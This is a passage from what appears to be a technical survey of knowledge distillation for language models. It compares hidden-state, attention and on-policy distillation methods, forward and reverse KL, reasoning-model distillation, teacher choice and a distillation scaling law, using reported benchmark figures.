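| Teacher, 12 layers | 83.7 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 94.3 | 69.1 | 85.2 | 65.3 |

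On most tasks, the soft targets contributed more than the hidden states. Halving the network lowered the RACE score by 11 points. Soft targets recovered 4.4 of those points and hidden states another 1.6. MNLI is the exception, because ordinary distillation gained nothing there and patient distillation gained 1.3 points. The ordinary student's MNLI score is somewhat uncertain, though, since Sun and colleagues give a different figure for the same student, 79.7, in another table.

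The tuning also favoured the new method a little. The researchers tried 27 combinations of temperature, α and learning rate for ordinary distillation. For patient distillation, they kept the best temperature and α from that search and tried 12 further combinations of β and learning rate.

Patient distillation did worse than ordinary distillation on the test set of MRPC, a task with little training data. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, and the average accuracy on the development set was 82.2% for fine-tuning, 82.8% for ordinary distillation and 83.5% for patient distillation. They concluded that the patient student had slightly overfitted the development set, which they had used to choose its settings. The gains on small tasks are therefore less certain than those on MNLI and QNLI.

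### Matching attention as well as hidden states

The patient loss subtracts one vector from another, so the student must be as wide as the teacher. *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction by training an extra matrix that converts the student's hidden states to the teacher's width. It also compared the hidden states of all tokens and added a loss on attention. For a text of 20 tokens, each attention head computes a 20 × 20 table of comparison scores between queries and keys, whatever the model's width. TinyBERT's training minimises the squared difference between the student's tables and the teacher's. Jiao and colleagues chose attention because earlier research had found that BERT's attention scores reflect syntax and show which words refer to the same thing. Each student head imitates one teacher head, so both models must have the same number of heads.

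TinyBERT is trained in two stages. In the first, the student learns to match the hidden states and attention of the original BERT on Wikipedia text. In the second, it learns from a BERT fine-tuned for the task, matching first its internal layers and then its soft targets. For this stage, Jiao and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each training example. They replaced each word with 40% probability, choosing from 15 candidates that came from BERT's predictions or a table of word vectors.

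The smaller TinyBERT has four layers, a width of 312 and 14.5 million parameters, 13% of BERT-base's total. It averaged 77.0 on the GLUE test sets, while its teacher scored 79.5. A four-layer student trained by patient distillation averaged 72.6, although it had more than three times as many parameters. The six-layer TinyBERT averaged 79.4, almost the same as its teacher. On MNLI it scored 84.6, compared with 81.5 for patient distillation and 82.6 for DistilBERT.

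Most of this lead may come from the altered training examples, which the competing models did not have. Without them, the four-layer TinyBERT's average on four development sets fell from 75.6 to 68.4, a larger drop than removing any single loss caused. Its MNLI score fell from 82.8 to 80.5, close to the 79.9 that the four-layer patient student scored on the test set. Attention seems to be the more useful of the two internal signals, since removing the attention loss lowered MNLI by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for the hidden-state loss.

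Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MINILM*, simplified the method. Their student, MiniLM, imitates only the attention block of the teacher's last layer, so nobody has to decide which layers to pair. They compared the attention proportions by KL divergence and added what they call value relations. These apply the attention formula to the values alone:

R = softmax(VVᵀ / √d)

The result is again a table with one row and one column per token, this time showing how similar the tokens' value vectors are, so a narrow student can match a wide teacher's table without a conversion matrix. As with DistilBERT, the distillation uses only general text.

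Wang, Wei and colleagues trained six-layer students of width 384 with the same data and settings for each method. They averaged scores on MNLI, SST-2 and SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. The average was 79.1 with soft targets alone, 81.1 with TinyBERT's losses and 81.9 with MiniLM's. Leaving out the value relations lowered the MNLI score by 1.3 points. Matching the same signals at several layers instead of only the last lowered the average by 0.6 points, and by 1.1 in a three-layer student.

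A MiniLM student still needs as many attention heads as its teacher. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020) also dropped that requirement in *MINILMv2*. They join the vectors of all heads end to end and cut the result into any number of equal pieces. For each piece, the student matches three of the teacher's tables, which compare queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values. The last layer was still the best to imitate for 12-layer teachers, but layer 19 or 21 worked better for 24-layer teachers.

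Their comparison also includes two baselines without a teacher. The averages below cover seven GLUE tasks and SQuAD 2.0. All the models except BERT-base have six layers of width 768, and TinyBERT appears without its second stage.

| Model | What the student imitates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without its top six layers | nothing | 76.2 |
| DistilBERT | soft targets and hidden states | 77.6 |
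| Small BERT, ordinary pre-training | nothing | 79.1 |
| TinyBERT | hidden states and attention | 79.1 |
| MiniLM | last layer's attention and value relations | 80.4 |
| MiniLMv2 | query, key and value relations | 81.0 |
| BERT-base | | 81.5 |

A small BERT trained without a teacher beat DistilBERT and equalled TinyBERT. MiniLM and MiniLMv2 beat that small BERT by 1.3 and 1.9 points, which is firmer evidence for distillation than anything in DistilBERT's own results. But the quality of the original model can matter as much. RoBERTa with its top six layers removed averaged 81.1 in the same comparison without any distillation.

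### Matching layers in the wrong order

Sun et al. and Jiao et al. both got their best results by pairing the student's layers with evenly spaced teacher layers, and later researchers proposed more elaborate pairings. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether the pairing matters. They distilled a fine-tuned BERT-base into three-layer students and matched the layers in normal order, in reverse order (the student's first layer imitates the highest of the selected teacher layers) and in random order. In a fourth version, all three student layers imitated the teacher's middle layer. The table shows accuracy on MNLI.

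| Matching | Weights copied from the teacher | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 63.2 |
| Normal order | 79.7 | 72.5 |
| Reverse order | 79.2 | 69.3 |
| Random order | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| All to the middle layer | 79.4 | 74.0 |

For students that started with copied weights, every kind of matching added about two points, and the order in which layers were paired changed the result by at most half a point. The order mattered more for students that started from random weights, but even the worst pairing scored six points higher than no matching. Pairing the layers in their normal order did not give the best result.

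Yu and colleagues explain this by angles. They drew lines from a student layer's vector to the vectors of two teacher layers and measured the angle between them. On MNLI and a translation task, the angle was usually acute, as one would expect if the teacher's layers resemble each other more than any of them resembles the student's. If the angle's cosine is 0.5, a small step towards one teacher layer also brings the student half that distance closer to the other. Training the student on the "wrong" layer therefore still moves it in roughly the right direction. This explains why the order matters so little, but not why a student answers more questions correctly when its hidden states are closer to the teacher's.

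Matching did not always help. On DART, a task in which the model turns structured facts into sentences, students with random starting weights scored 38.8 without matching and between 32.6 and 33.9 with it. These are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference texts. Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting but did not test this. When students started with copied weights, matching raised the score from 46.3 to 47.9 in normal order and 48.5 in reverse.

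The results for English–Romanian translation are also weaker than the paper's general conclusion suggests. With copied weights, matching in normal order raised BLEU only from 22.4 to 22.7, and the three unusual pairings all lowered it slightly. Yu and colleagues left out CoLA, the grammar task, where TinyBERT's layer pairing had mattered most. The four-layer TinyBERT scored 50.8 there when matched to evenly spaced teacher layers, but 35.9 with the top four and 38.5 with the bottom four. On MNLI those choices differed by only 2.2 points. The finding that order hardly matters is therefore well supported for large classification tasks but less so elsewhere.

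### How much comes from the starting weights

Sun and colleagues started all their students from BERT's lowest layers, so their results could not show how much this choice contributed. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues varied both the starting layers and the training signal in their 2023 comparison. They distilled a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base into three-layer students and averaged the scores over seven GLUE tasks.

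| Training signal | Layers 4, 8, 12 copied | Layers 1, 8, 12 copied | Layers 1, 2, 3 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 71.8 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Hidden states, classification token | 73.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| Hidden states, all tokens | 75.8 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention scores (squared error) | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Attention proportions (KL divergence) | 77.0 | 77.2 | 77.7 |

The choice of layers to copy changed the result of ordinary distillation by 7.6 points, more than any change of training signal did. The difference was much larger on QNLI, where ordinary distillation reached 86.2% with layers 1, 2 and 3 but only 66.5% with layers 4, 8 and 12. Copying layer 1 instead of layer 4 raised the second figure to 82.9%. One likely reason is that layer 4 receives raw embeddings in the student, and fine-tuning briefly on one task may be too short for the layer to adapt.

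Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that patient distillation had looked so impressive because the students started with copies of the lowest layers. This explains why all of Sun and colleagues' six-layer students scored well, but not why patient distillation beat ordinary distillation in that experiment, since both students started from the same layers. The 2023 comparison found no such gain. With the lowest layers copied, students that imitated the classification token averaged 78.5, while those trained by ordinary distillation averaged 79.4.

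The 2023 experiments used a slightly different method from Sun and colleagues'. Each student layer imitated the teacher layer it came from, so a student built from layers 1, 2 and 3 learned from the upper part of the teacher only through the teacher's final output. Sun and colleagues' students also started from the lowest layers, but they imitated layers as high as the tenth. Nobody has yet repeated that combination in a controlled comparison of this kind.

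In both re-tests, hidden-state matching helped most when the student started badly. In one, it added 4.0 points for students built from layers 4, 8 and 12, if the loss covered all tokens, and nothing for students built from layers 1, 2 and 3. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, it added two points on MNLI for students with copied weights and up to eleven for those with random weights.

Attention matching gave the steadiest results, with averages between 76.5 and 77.7 whichever layers the student started from. It was the best choice for students built from layers 4, 8 and 12 and the worst for those built from layers 1, 2 and 3. The comparison does not explain this stability.

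The starting weights mattered much less when distillation took place during pre-training. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues trained six-layer students on BERT's original text for 100,000 steps. Ordinary distillation gave an average of 79.3 from random weights and 79.6 from BERT's first six layers. Attention matching gave 81.3 from random weights and 80.8 from copied ones. In DistilBERT's ablation, by contrast, random weights had lowered the score by 3.7 points. The proposed explanation is that a student with enough training on general text can learn whatever the copied layers would have supplied. Only the classification-token signal still depended heavily on the starting weights, with 73.4 from random weights and 77.9 from copied ones.

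These runs also took about a sixth of the computation that DistilBERT's did. They used short texts of 128 tokens and finished in 58 hours on an A100 GPU, which is about twice as fast as the V100s DistilBERT used for 720 GPU-hours.

The pre-training results disagree with MiniLM's in one respect. Squared error on raw attention scores reached 81.3, while MiniLM's combination of attention proportions and value relations reached 80.0. Most of the difference came from CoLA. The original MiniLM trained for four times as many steps, so the ranking may depend on the length of training.

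### Choosing a training signal

For a single-task classifier, the 2023 comparison supports copying the teacher's lowest layers into the student and distilling on soft targets. Adding the patient loss requires little extra computation, so it is worth trying on a large dataset, but the trial needs a validation set big enough to detect a one-point gain. If the student can't copy the teacher's layers because its width is different, attention matching is the safer choice. It is also the best-supported choice for a general-purpose encoder distilled on unlabelled text.

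Evidence about text-generating models is newer and more mixed. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained decoders of 123 million and 735 million parameters from random weights, with a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher. They gave every method the same amount of computation and the same grid of settings. In one version of hidden-layer distillation, the student matched the teacher's middle layer and its outputs at the same time. In the other, the lower half of the student learned to match the middle layer before ordinary distillation began.

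For the smaller student, the best perplexity was 21.4 without a teacher, 20.2 with ordinary distillation and 20.1 with the two-phase version. For the larger student, it was 14.0 without a teacher and 13.6 with either method. Two-phase training lowered perplexity slightly at every setting in the grid, but most of the improvement came at settings where ordinary distillation worked badly. On the other tests, neither version was consistently better than ordinary distillation.

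Guigon and colleagues offer several reasons why earlier papers reported larger gains. Those papers usually compared methods on the same amount of text, without counting the extra computation that hidden-state matching needs. They often tuned the new method more carefully than the baseline, and most of them studied encoders that were already pre-trained. Hidden states also take more storage when a developer saves the teacher's signals in advance. The developer can keep just the 128 largest logits for each token, whereas one hidden state of this teacher has 2,560 numbers. Guigon and colleagues therefore matched a single layer, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from matching more.

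Developers who train a small decoder from scratch get more for their effort by tuning ordinary distillation than by adding a hidden-state loss. The case for the extra loss is stronger when the student consists of layers copied from a larger decoder. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports such a test with Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer decoder. Students with 9, 18 and 24 copied layers scored 2–3% higher with hidden-state matching than with distillation on logits alone. As in encoders, the extra signal seems to help a student that starts out damaged.

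Matching hidden layers has also helped train small decoders to follow instructions. *DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each intermediate hidden state by the model's output matrix to get the next-token distribution the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The student learns to match the teacher's intermediate distributions, so a difference between two hidden states matters only to the extent that it would change the predicted tokens.

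They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model into two smaller ones and scored the answers by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The figures are averages over five test sets.

| Training signal | 120 million parameters | 340 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Output and hidden states | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| Output and intermediate predictions | 21.1 | 23.7 |

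Plain hidden-state matching helped the smaller student a lot but barely helped the larger one, while matching intermediate predictions helped both. The choice of layers again made little difference. Matching the first five layers, the last five or five spaced ones always beat output-only training, and matching a single middle layer gave 86% of the gain from five. The method slows training and uses so much memory that with six intermediate layers it no longer fit on a 40 GB GPU.

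Whether teacher and student share an origin also matters. When two networks train separately, the 17th number in one network's hidden state does not correspond to the 17th in the other's. In *OPRD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and found no similarity between their full hidden states. When they projected both onto eight suitable dimensions, the similarity rose to 95%. With 2,048 dimensions it was only 77%, so the researchers match only the few dimensions that the two models share.

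Their clearest gain came when the teacher was a further-trained copy of the student. Matching hidden states on text the student generated scored 2.7 points higher than the best output-only method on a set of competition mathematics problems, and training was 1.44 times as fast. However, the two models were the same size, so this experiment provides little evidence about compression.

*OPMD* (2026) points out that a hidden state can be close to the teacher's but still be unusable by the student's later layers. It proposes feeding converted teacher states into the unchanged student, training the conversion until the student can use them, and only then training the student to produce such states itself. When the teacher and student come from different model families, output-only distillation is the sensible starting point, and a hidden-state loss should be kept only if it improves the student's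 answers on held-out text.

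## Distilling models that write text

A classifier trains on the same kind of input that it will later receive, but a decoder writes part of its own input. In ordinary distillation, it learns to predict each next token in text written by a person or by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it picks an early token that the teacher would have avoided, it has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, and it has not been trained to recover.

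Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose a student gets one token in 1,000 wrong while the text so far is correct, and gets every token wrong after its first mistake. On average, about five tokens will be wrong in a 100-token answer and about 368 in a 1,000-token answer. If the student recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

That is the worst case, and *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers disagree about how much the mismatch matters in practice. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which describes a different method from MiniLM, measured the effect in a GPT-2 student with 125 million parameters. The extra error kept growing as answers got longer with older distillation methods, but it stopped growing after about 150 tokens when the student had trained on text it wrote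 itself.

### Written answers, probabilities or the student's own text

The simplest way to distil a decoder is to have the teacher write answers to a set of prompts and then fine-tune the student on them. Kim and Rush introduced this in 2016 as sequence-level distillation. In their version, according to *From Teacher to Student* (2025), the teacher writes by beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and looks for the most probable one. The student needs only the text, so the method works even when the teacher sits behind a paid service or uses a different vocabulary. It also lets a company train on a rival's outputs, which has become a dispute between US and Chinese developers. (Written answers can pass on traits of the teacher that nobody meant to transfer, too.)

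A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the teacher's full probability distribution at every position, as DistilBERT's training did for masked words. The teacher then only has to process existing text, which is faster than generating it. The teacher and student normally need the same vocabulary.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates answers and the teacher provides a training signal on them. When the student makes a mistake, it learns how the teacher would continue from that point, which it couldn't learn from a fixed collection of good answers.

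Gu and colleagues compared these methods using a LLaMA teacher with 13 billion parameters and a LLaMA student with 7 billion. The table shows their results averaged over instruction-following tests. The last column gives GPT-4's rating of the model's answers as a percentage of its rating of the reference answers.

| Training of the 7B student | Rouge-L (five tests) | GPT-4 rating (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
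| Human-written answers, no teacher | 26.6 | 67.9 |
| Teacher's written answers | 27.5 | 69.2 |
| Teacher's probabilities on human-written answers | 27.5 | 69.0 |
| On-policy (MiniLLM) | 29.7 | 71.2 |
| Teacher, 13B | 29.4 | 73.2 |

The two older methods tie, and on-policy training beats both by about two points. The student's Rouge-L is slightly higher than the teacher's, perhaps because the teacher was trained only on fixed text and so also suffers from exposure bias. GPT-4 still preferred the teacher's answers. But MiniLLM also replaced forward KL with reverse KL, so we can't tell from this table how much of the gain came from training on the student's own text.

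### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL, the usual loss on soft targets, averages log(pᵢ / qᵢ) over the teacher's distribution p. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the student's, q:

reverse KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The choice matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly, or when its training ends too early. Suppose the teacher gives two possible next tokens equally high probability and a third almost none. One student spreads its probability over all three, and another puts nearly all of it on one of the two likely tokens.

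| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good token A | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Good token B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Bad token C | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Forward KL gives the broad student the better (lower) score. The narrow student scores badly because it gives token B a probability of only 0.02, while the teacher gives it 0.49. That token alone contributes 0.49 × log(0.49 / 0.02) = 1.57, which the other terms reduce to 1.24. The broad student gives token C too much probability, but this has little effect on its score because forward KL weights each term by the teacher's probability, which is 0.02 for token C. Reverse KL weights each term by the student's probability, so token C adds 0.33 × log(0.33 / 0.02) = 0.93 to the broad student's score, while token B has little effect on the narrow student's score.

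The broad student picks the bad token a third of the time. In answers with ten such positions, it would avoid that token at all ten only 2% of the time, while the narrow student would do so 82% of the time, the same as the teacher. But the narrow student would write nearly the same answer every time, without the teacher's variety. Fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers has the same tendency as forward KL, because the examples come from the teacher's distribution.

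*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that early distillation work used forward KL, while recent work on language models increasingly favours reverse KL. When Agarwal and colleagues moved from forward towards reverse KL on news summarisation, the summaries became less varied and, at temperature 1, were often better. The choice of divergence made little difference when the student always chose its most probable token. The example above shows why, since both students would then choose token A.

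Gu and colleagues report almost no loss of diversity with reverse KL. In their student's answers, 99.0% of four-token sequences were distinct, compared with 99.3% for the teacher. This measures variety of wording, but they didn't test whether the student gives different answers to the same prompt. They argued that one correct answer is enough for many uses.

The best divergence depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that forward KL worked well for arithmetic, reverse KL for following instructions, and a blend of the two for translation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment on synthetic tasks that varied the divergence and the source of the text separately. Forward KL transferred facts better, whichever model wrote the text. Training on the student's text made correct multi-step answers more likely with either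 divergence. A developer who wants a student to learn new facts therefore has a reason to keep forward KL, even in on-policy training.

### The on-policy procedure

The idea comes from imitation learning in robotics, where an expert labels the situations that a learner gets itself into. A method called ImitKD brought it to text in 2020, using a mixture of student-written and fixed answers. MiniLLM and GKD, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, both appeared in June 2023 and established the present form. GKD is the simpler of the two:

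1. Start with a student that can already write adequate answers, usually after ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Take a batch of prompts and let the student write an answer to each at temperature 1. In a chosen fraction of batches, use answers from a fixed dataset instead.
3. Run the teacher over these answers to get its distribution for the next token at every position, given what the student has written so far.
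4. Compute the divergence between the two models' distributions at each position and average it over the answer.
5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that average, treating the answer as fixed text.
6. Repeat with the updated student, which will now write somewhat different answers.

The smaller student generates each answer instead of the larger teacher. The teacher can then process all the positions of the finished answer in parallel.

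Agarwal and colleagues tested this on T5 models, which have both an encoder and a decoder. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. With only 5% of the news articles and no human summaries, it beat distillation that used the full dataset and its summaries. The models used for arithmetic were weak by today's standards, and the teacher solved only 27.9% of the GSM8K word problems. But the experiments varied the source of the text while holding the divergence constant, and training on the student's own text generally worked better.

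MiniLLM's loss also accounts for each token's effect on the rest of the answer. If a token leads to problems 50 tokens later, MiniLLM penalises the student for choosing it, whereas GKD corrects only the later tokens. This makes the training signal noisier, and Gu and colleagues needed several additional techniques to stabilise it.

Many recent versions save memory by using only the token the student generated. The training signal is log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. If the student gave it a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.1 and the token becomes more likely. With the probabilities reversed, the signal is −1.1 and the token becomes less likely. As Song and Zheng point out, a negative signal doesn't indicate which token should replace the discouraged one, so training does almost nothing to raise the probability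 of a good alternative that the student rates as very unlikely.

### Distilled reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Developers usually train this ability by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and successful attempts become more likely. DeepSeek trained its large model R1 this way. It then used sequence-level distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 example answers prepared with R1's help. *AraReasoner* (2025) lists distilled versions built on Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

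*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the 32-billion-parameter student with a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the student scored 72.6% and the directly trained model 47.0%. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, at 94.3% against 91.6%. At least in that run, the small model apparently learned less by trial and error than from a much larger model's written solutions.

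The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on teacher-written answers. The student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 before either method, 67.6% after reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng report that reinforcement learning used 17,920 GPU-hours and distillation used 1,800. One reason for the difference is that a teacher provides a signal for every token, while reinforcement learning typically provides one reward for a whole answer. Common versions of reinforcement learning also learn nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

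Neither comparison includes the cost of training the teacher. Leaving it out is reasonable for a developer who already has a teacher, but it can change the result for one who doesn't. Song and Zheng describe a project that used on-policy distillation to merge several specialist models into one. The merging cost less than a fifth as much as reinforcement learning in each specialist's field. Once the researchers included training the specialists, the total cost was 14–19% higher than for reinforcement learning.

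On-policy distillation also did badly when tested during pre-training. MiniLLM had the same computation budget as ordinary pre-training, but that budget included running the teacher, so its students got fewer updates. They scored lower on average than ordinarily pre-trained models at all three sizes. The method looks most useful late in training, when the student can already write and the alternative is compute-heavy reinforcement learning.

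### What the student takes from the teacher

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated which of the teacher's choices improve its answers. Their student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and their teacher had 4 billion. At 14% of positions in the student's mathematical solutions, the two models ranked different next tokens highest.

The researchers chose ten problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and the student solved in none. They took nearly 6,000 places in the student's failed solutions where the two models disagreed, replaced the student's token with the teacher's at one place at a time, and let the student finish. The student then succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it tried again from the same place, a gain of 1.41 points. When the teacher wrote 128 tokens before the student took over again, the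 gain was 16.5 points.

Repeated corrections helped far more. On 200 randomly chosen problems, the student alone solved 28.4%. When Li and colleagues replaced its token with the teacher's at about 90% of the disagreements, roughly 400 times per solution, it solved 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. About 25 replacements per solution raised accuracy to 36% when the disagreements were chosen at random, and to about 54% when those with the largest KL divergence were chosen. The teacher's advantage thus consists of many small choices, some much more valuable than others.

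Training transferred only part of this advantage. After on-policy distillation, the student agreed with the teacher at 35.5% of the positions where they had originally disagreed, but new disagreements also appeared, equal to 12.9% of the original number. Greater agreement did not reliably improve answers either. In several pairs of models, accuracy stagnated or fell while agreement kept rising. Li and colleagues suspect that training disturbed the student's other choices. In some runs, the student's most probable token still matched the teacher's, but the student gave it a lower probability and therefore generated it less often.

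A common shortcut for saving computation also limited what the student learned. The loss compared only the 16 tokens that the student ranked highest, and at 9% of disagreements, the token the teacher ranked highest was not among them. After training, the student agreed with the teacher at 14.6% of these positions, compared with 37.0% of the other positions where they had disagreed. Correcting a single token at one of these positions had raised the success rate by 5.3 points, although mainly because the student was especially likely to fail without the correction.

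Song and Zheng report an experiment in which researchers trained a student only on the fifth of tokens to which it had given the lowest probability. This worked as well as training on all of them. When the researchers replaced the teacher's signal on those tokens with a fixed penalty, the student did about equally well. It improved by avoiding its own unlikely tokens, which required no teacher. The experiment covered only the version of distillation that scores the token the student wrote, so it doesn't show that full distributions are useless. Anyone who credits an improvement to the teacher should run this control, which takes little compute.

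### Answers that grow until training collapses

On-policy distillation can fail suddenly. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three teacher-student pairs on mathematical problems. The students improved at first, but then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all their answers began running to the length limit. Between 30% and 60% ended in long repetitive passages, and accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply.

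The loss encourages repetition. Once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, another repetition is easy to predict, and the teacher gives it an even higher probability than the student does. This makes log p − log q positive, so training rewards the repetition. Luo and colleagues found that repetitive tokens earned larger rewards than others throughout training, but were at first too rare to have much effect. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens and their average reward was four to nine times that of the rest, so every update made further repetition more likely.

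Gu and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2023, when small students learned to write repeated phrases that the teacher rated highly. They made such phrases rarer by sampling each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. Without this mixing, the Rouge-L score of a small GPT-2 student fell from 24.6 to 20.4. Their method, MiniLLM, also tended to produce very short or empty answers, because its loss sums the disagreement with the teacher over all remaining tokens, so longer answers accumulate more loss. Without a correction for length, the score fell to 14.7. In both cases the reverse KL kept falling while the text got worse, so a falling training loss does not show that the text is improving.

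Luo and colleagues propose Stable-OPD, which combines two remedies. One penalises the student for moving too far from its starting point, and the other adds a complete written solution for every problem to the training batch. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematical problems.

| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | 31.9 | 44.1 |
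| Reinforcement learning | 30.1 | 45.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9 | 43.8 |
| Stable-OPD | 36.1 | 47.6 |

Plain on-policy distillation came last for both students, the reverse of the Qwen3 result. Stable-OPD came first, but most of its gain seems to come from the written solutions. In a separate test on the smaller student, the penalty raised accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter teachers in these experiments, wrote those solutions. Stable-OPD also trained on 46,000 solutions in total, while plain on-policy distillation used 33,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more and better examples rather than from greater stability.

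### Teachers that fail on the student's text

A teacher that solves a problem easily from the beginning may do badly when it has to continue a student's flawed attempt. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a teacher's accuracy in completing solutions declines as the part written by the student gets longer. Li and colleagues likewise found that late points in a failed solution were harder to rescue, even if the teacher wrote everything from there on. (A teacher that is stronger overall doesn't always help either, since past some point it can produce a worse student.)

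Corrections from the teacher can also make the student less accurate. On problems that the student sometimes solved and the teacher did not, the teacher's tokens reduced the student's correct answers from five to three in 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

Song and Zheng describe several designs that address this. In some, the teacher first trains on the student's unfinished attempts so that it learns to recover from them. Another tests the teacher on each problem and switches to reinforcement learning where its answers are poor. The teacher's confidence did not consistently indicate which problems it would answer poorly.

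Other designs avoid the late, unreliable part of an answer. FOPD trains on short openings at first and lengthens them as the student improves, and a related method does the same to repair pruned models. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, FOPD cut training time on eight A100 GPUs from 148 hours to 53 and kept benchmark accuracy within half a point of full-length training. For a weaker student, very short openings lowered accuracy on tasks outside the training domain, so the time saved depends on how much a student can infer about the rest of an answer from its opening.

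## Choosing the teacher, the student's size and the budget

A stronger teacher may not produce a better student. Sun and colleagues tested this in their work on patient distillation, using ordinary distillation on soft targets and true labels. When they replaced the 12-layer BERT-base teacher with the 24-layer BERT-large, their six-layer student's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 80.2% on MNLI but fell from 88.3% to 87.5% on QNLI. BERT-large itself beat BERT-base by about two points on both tasks, so little of its advantage reached the student. Even the MNLI gain may be noise, since the paper also reports 80.2% elsewhere for the student taught by BERT-base.

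Sun and colleagues also built a student from the first six layers of BERT-large. It had 108 million parameters, 1.6 times as many as the student built from BERT-base, but it scored only 75.3% on MNLI and 53.7% on RTE, the latter close to guessing. They suspect that the first six of 24 layers don't compute the high-level features a classifier needs. A larger student can therefore still perform poorly if its starting weights are poor.

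### Teacher assistants

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues had already found this problem in image recognition (*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, 2019). They trained a network of two convolutional layers with teachers of 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. The larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher grew. A larger teacher makes better predictions, which helps the student, but its behaviour is harder for a small network to copy. Its predictions are also more confident, so its soft targets contain less information about the wrong answers.

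Their remedy was a teacher assistant, a medium-sized network that learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the student scored 70.2% without a teacher, 72.6% with the ten-layer teacher and 73.5% with a four-layer assistant in between. Across five comparisons, using an assistant raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over ordinary distillation. The best assistant usually had an accuracy, rather than a size, about halfway between the student's and the teacher's.

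The gains were even smaller for transformers. In the MiniLM experiments, Wang, Wei and colleagues used an assistant with the teacher's 12 layers and the student's narrower width. The assistant raised the average score by 0.2 points for a six-layer student, 0.3 for a four-layer one and 0.5 for a three-layer one. An assistant needs its own full distillation run, so it is hard to justify unless the student is very small or the developer wants to release the assistant too.

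A better teacher of the same size did more. When Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced BERT-base with a model of equal size that had trained on 160 GB of text, the six-layer student's average on three tasks rose from 82.1 to 83.5. (The student also trained on the larger collection, so the teacher may not deserve all the credit.)

*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that move from weaker to stronger teachers as the student improves. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) keeps the strong teacher and runs the student's layers repeatedly, which adds computation but no parameters.

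### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues replaced such case-by-case tests with a formula. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted the results of 697 distillation runs:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's average cross-entropy loss per token on real text, and L_T is the teacher's. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L_alone is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants.

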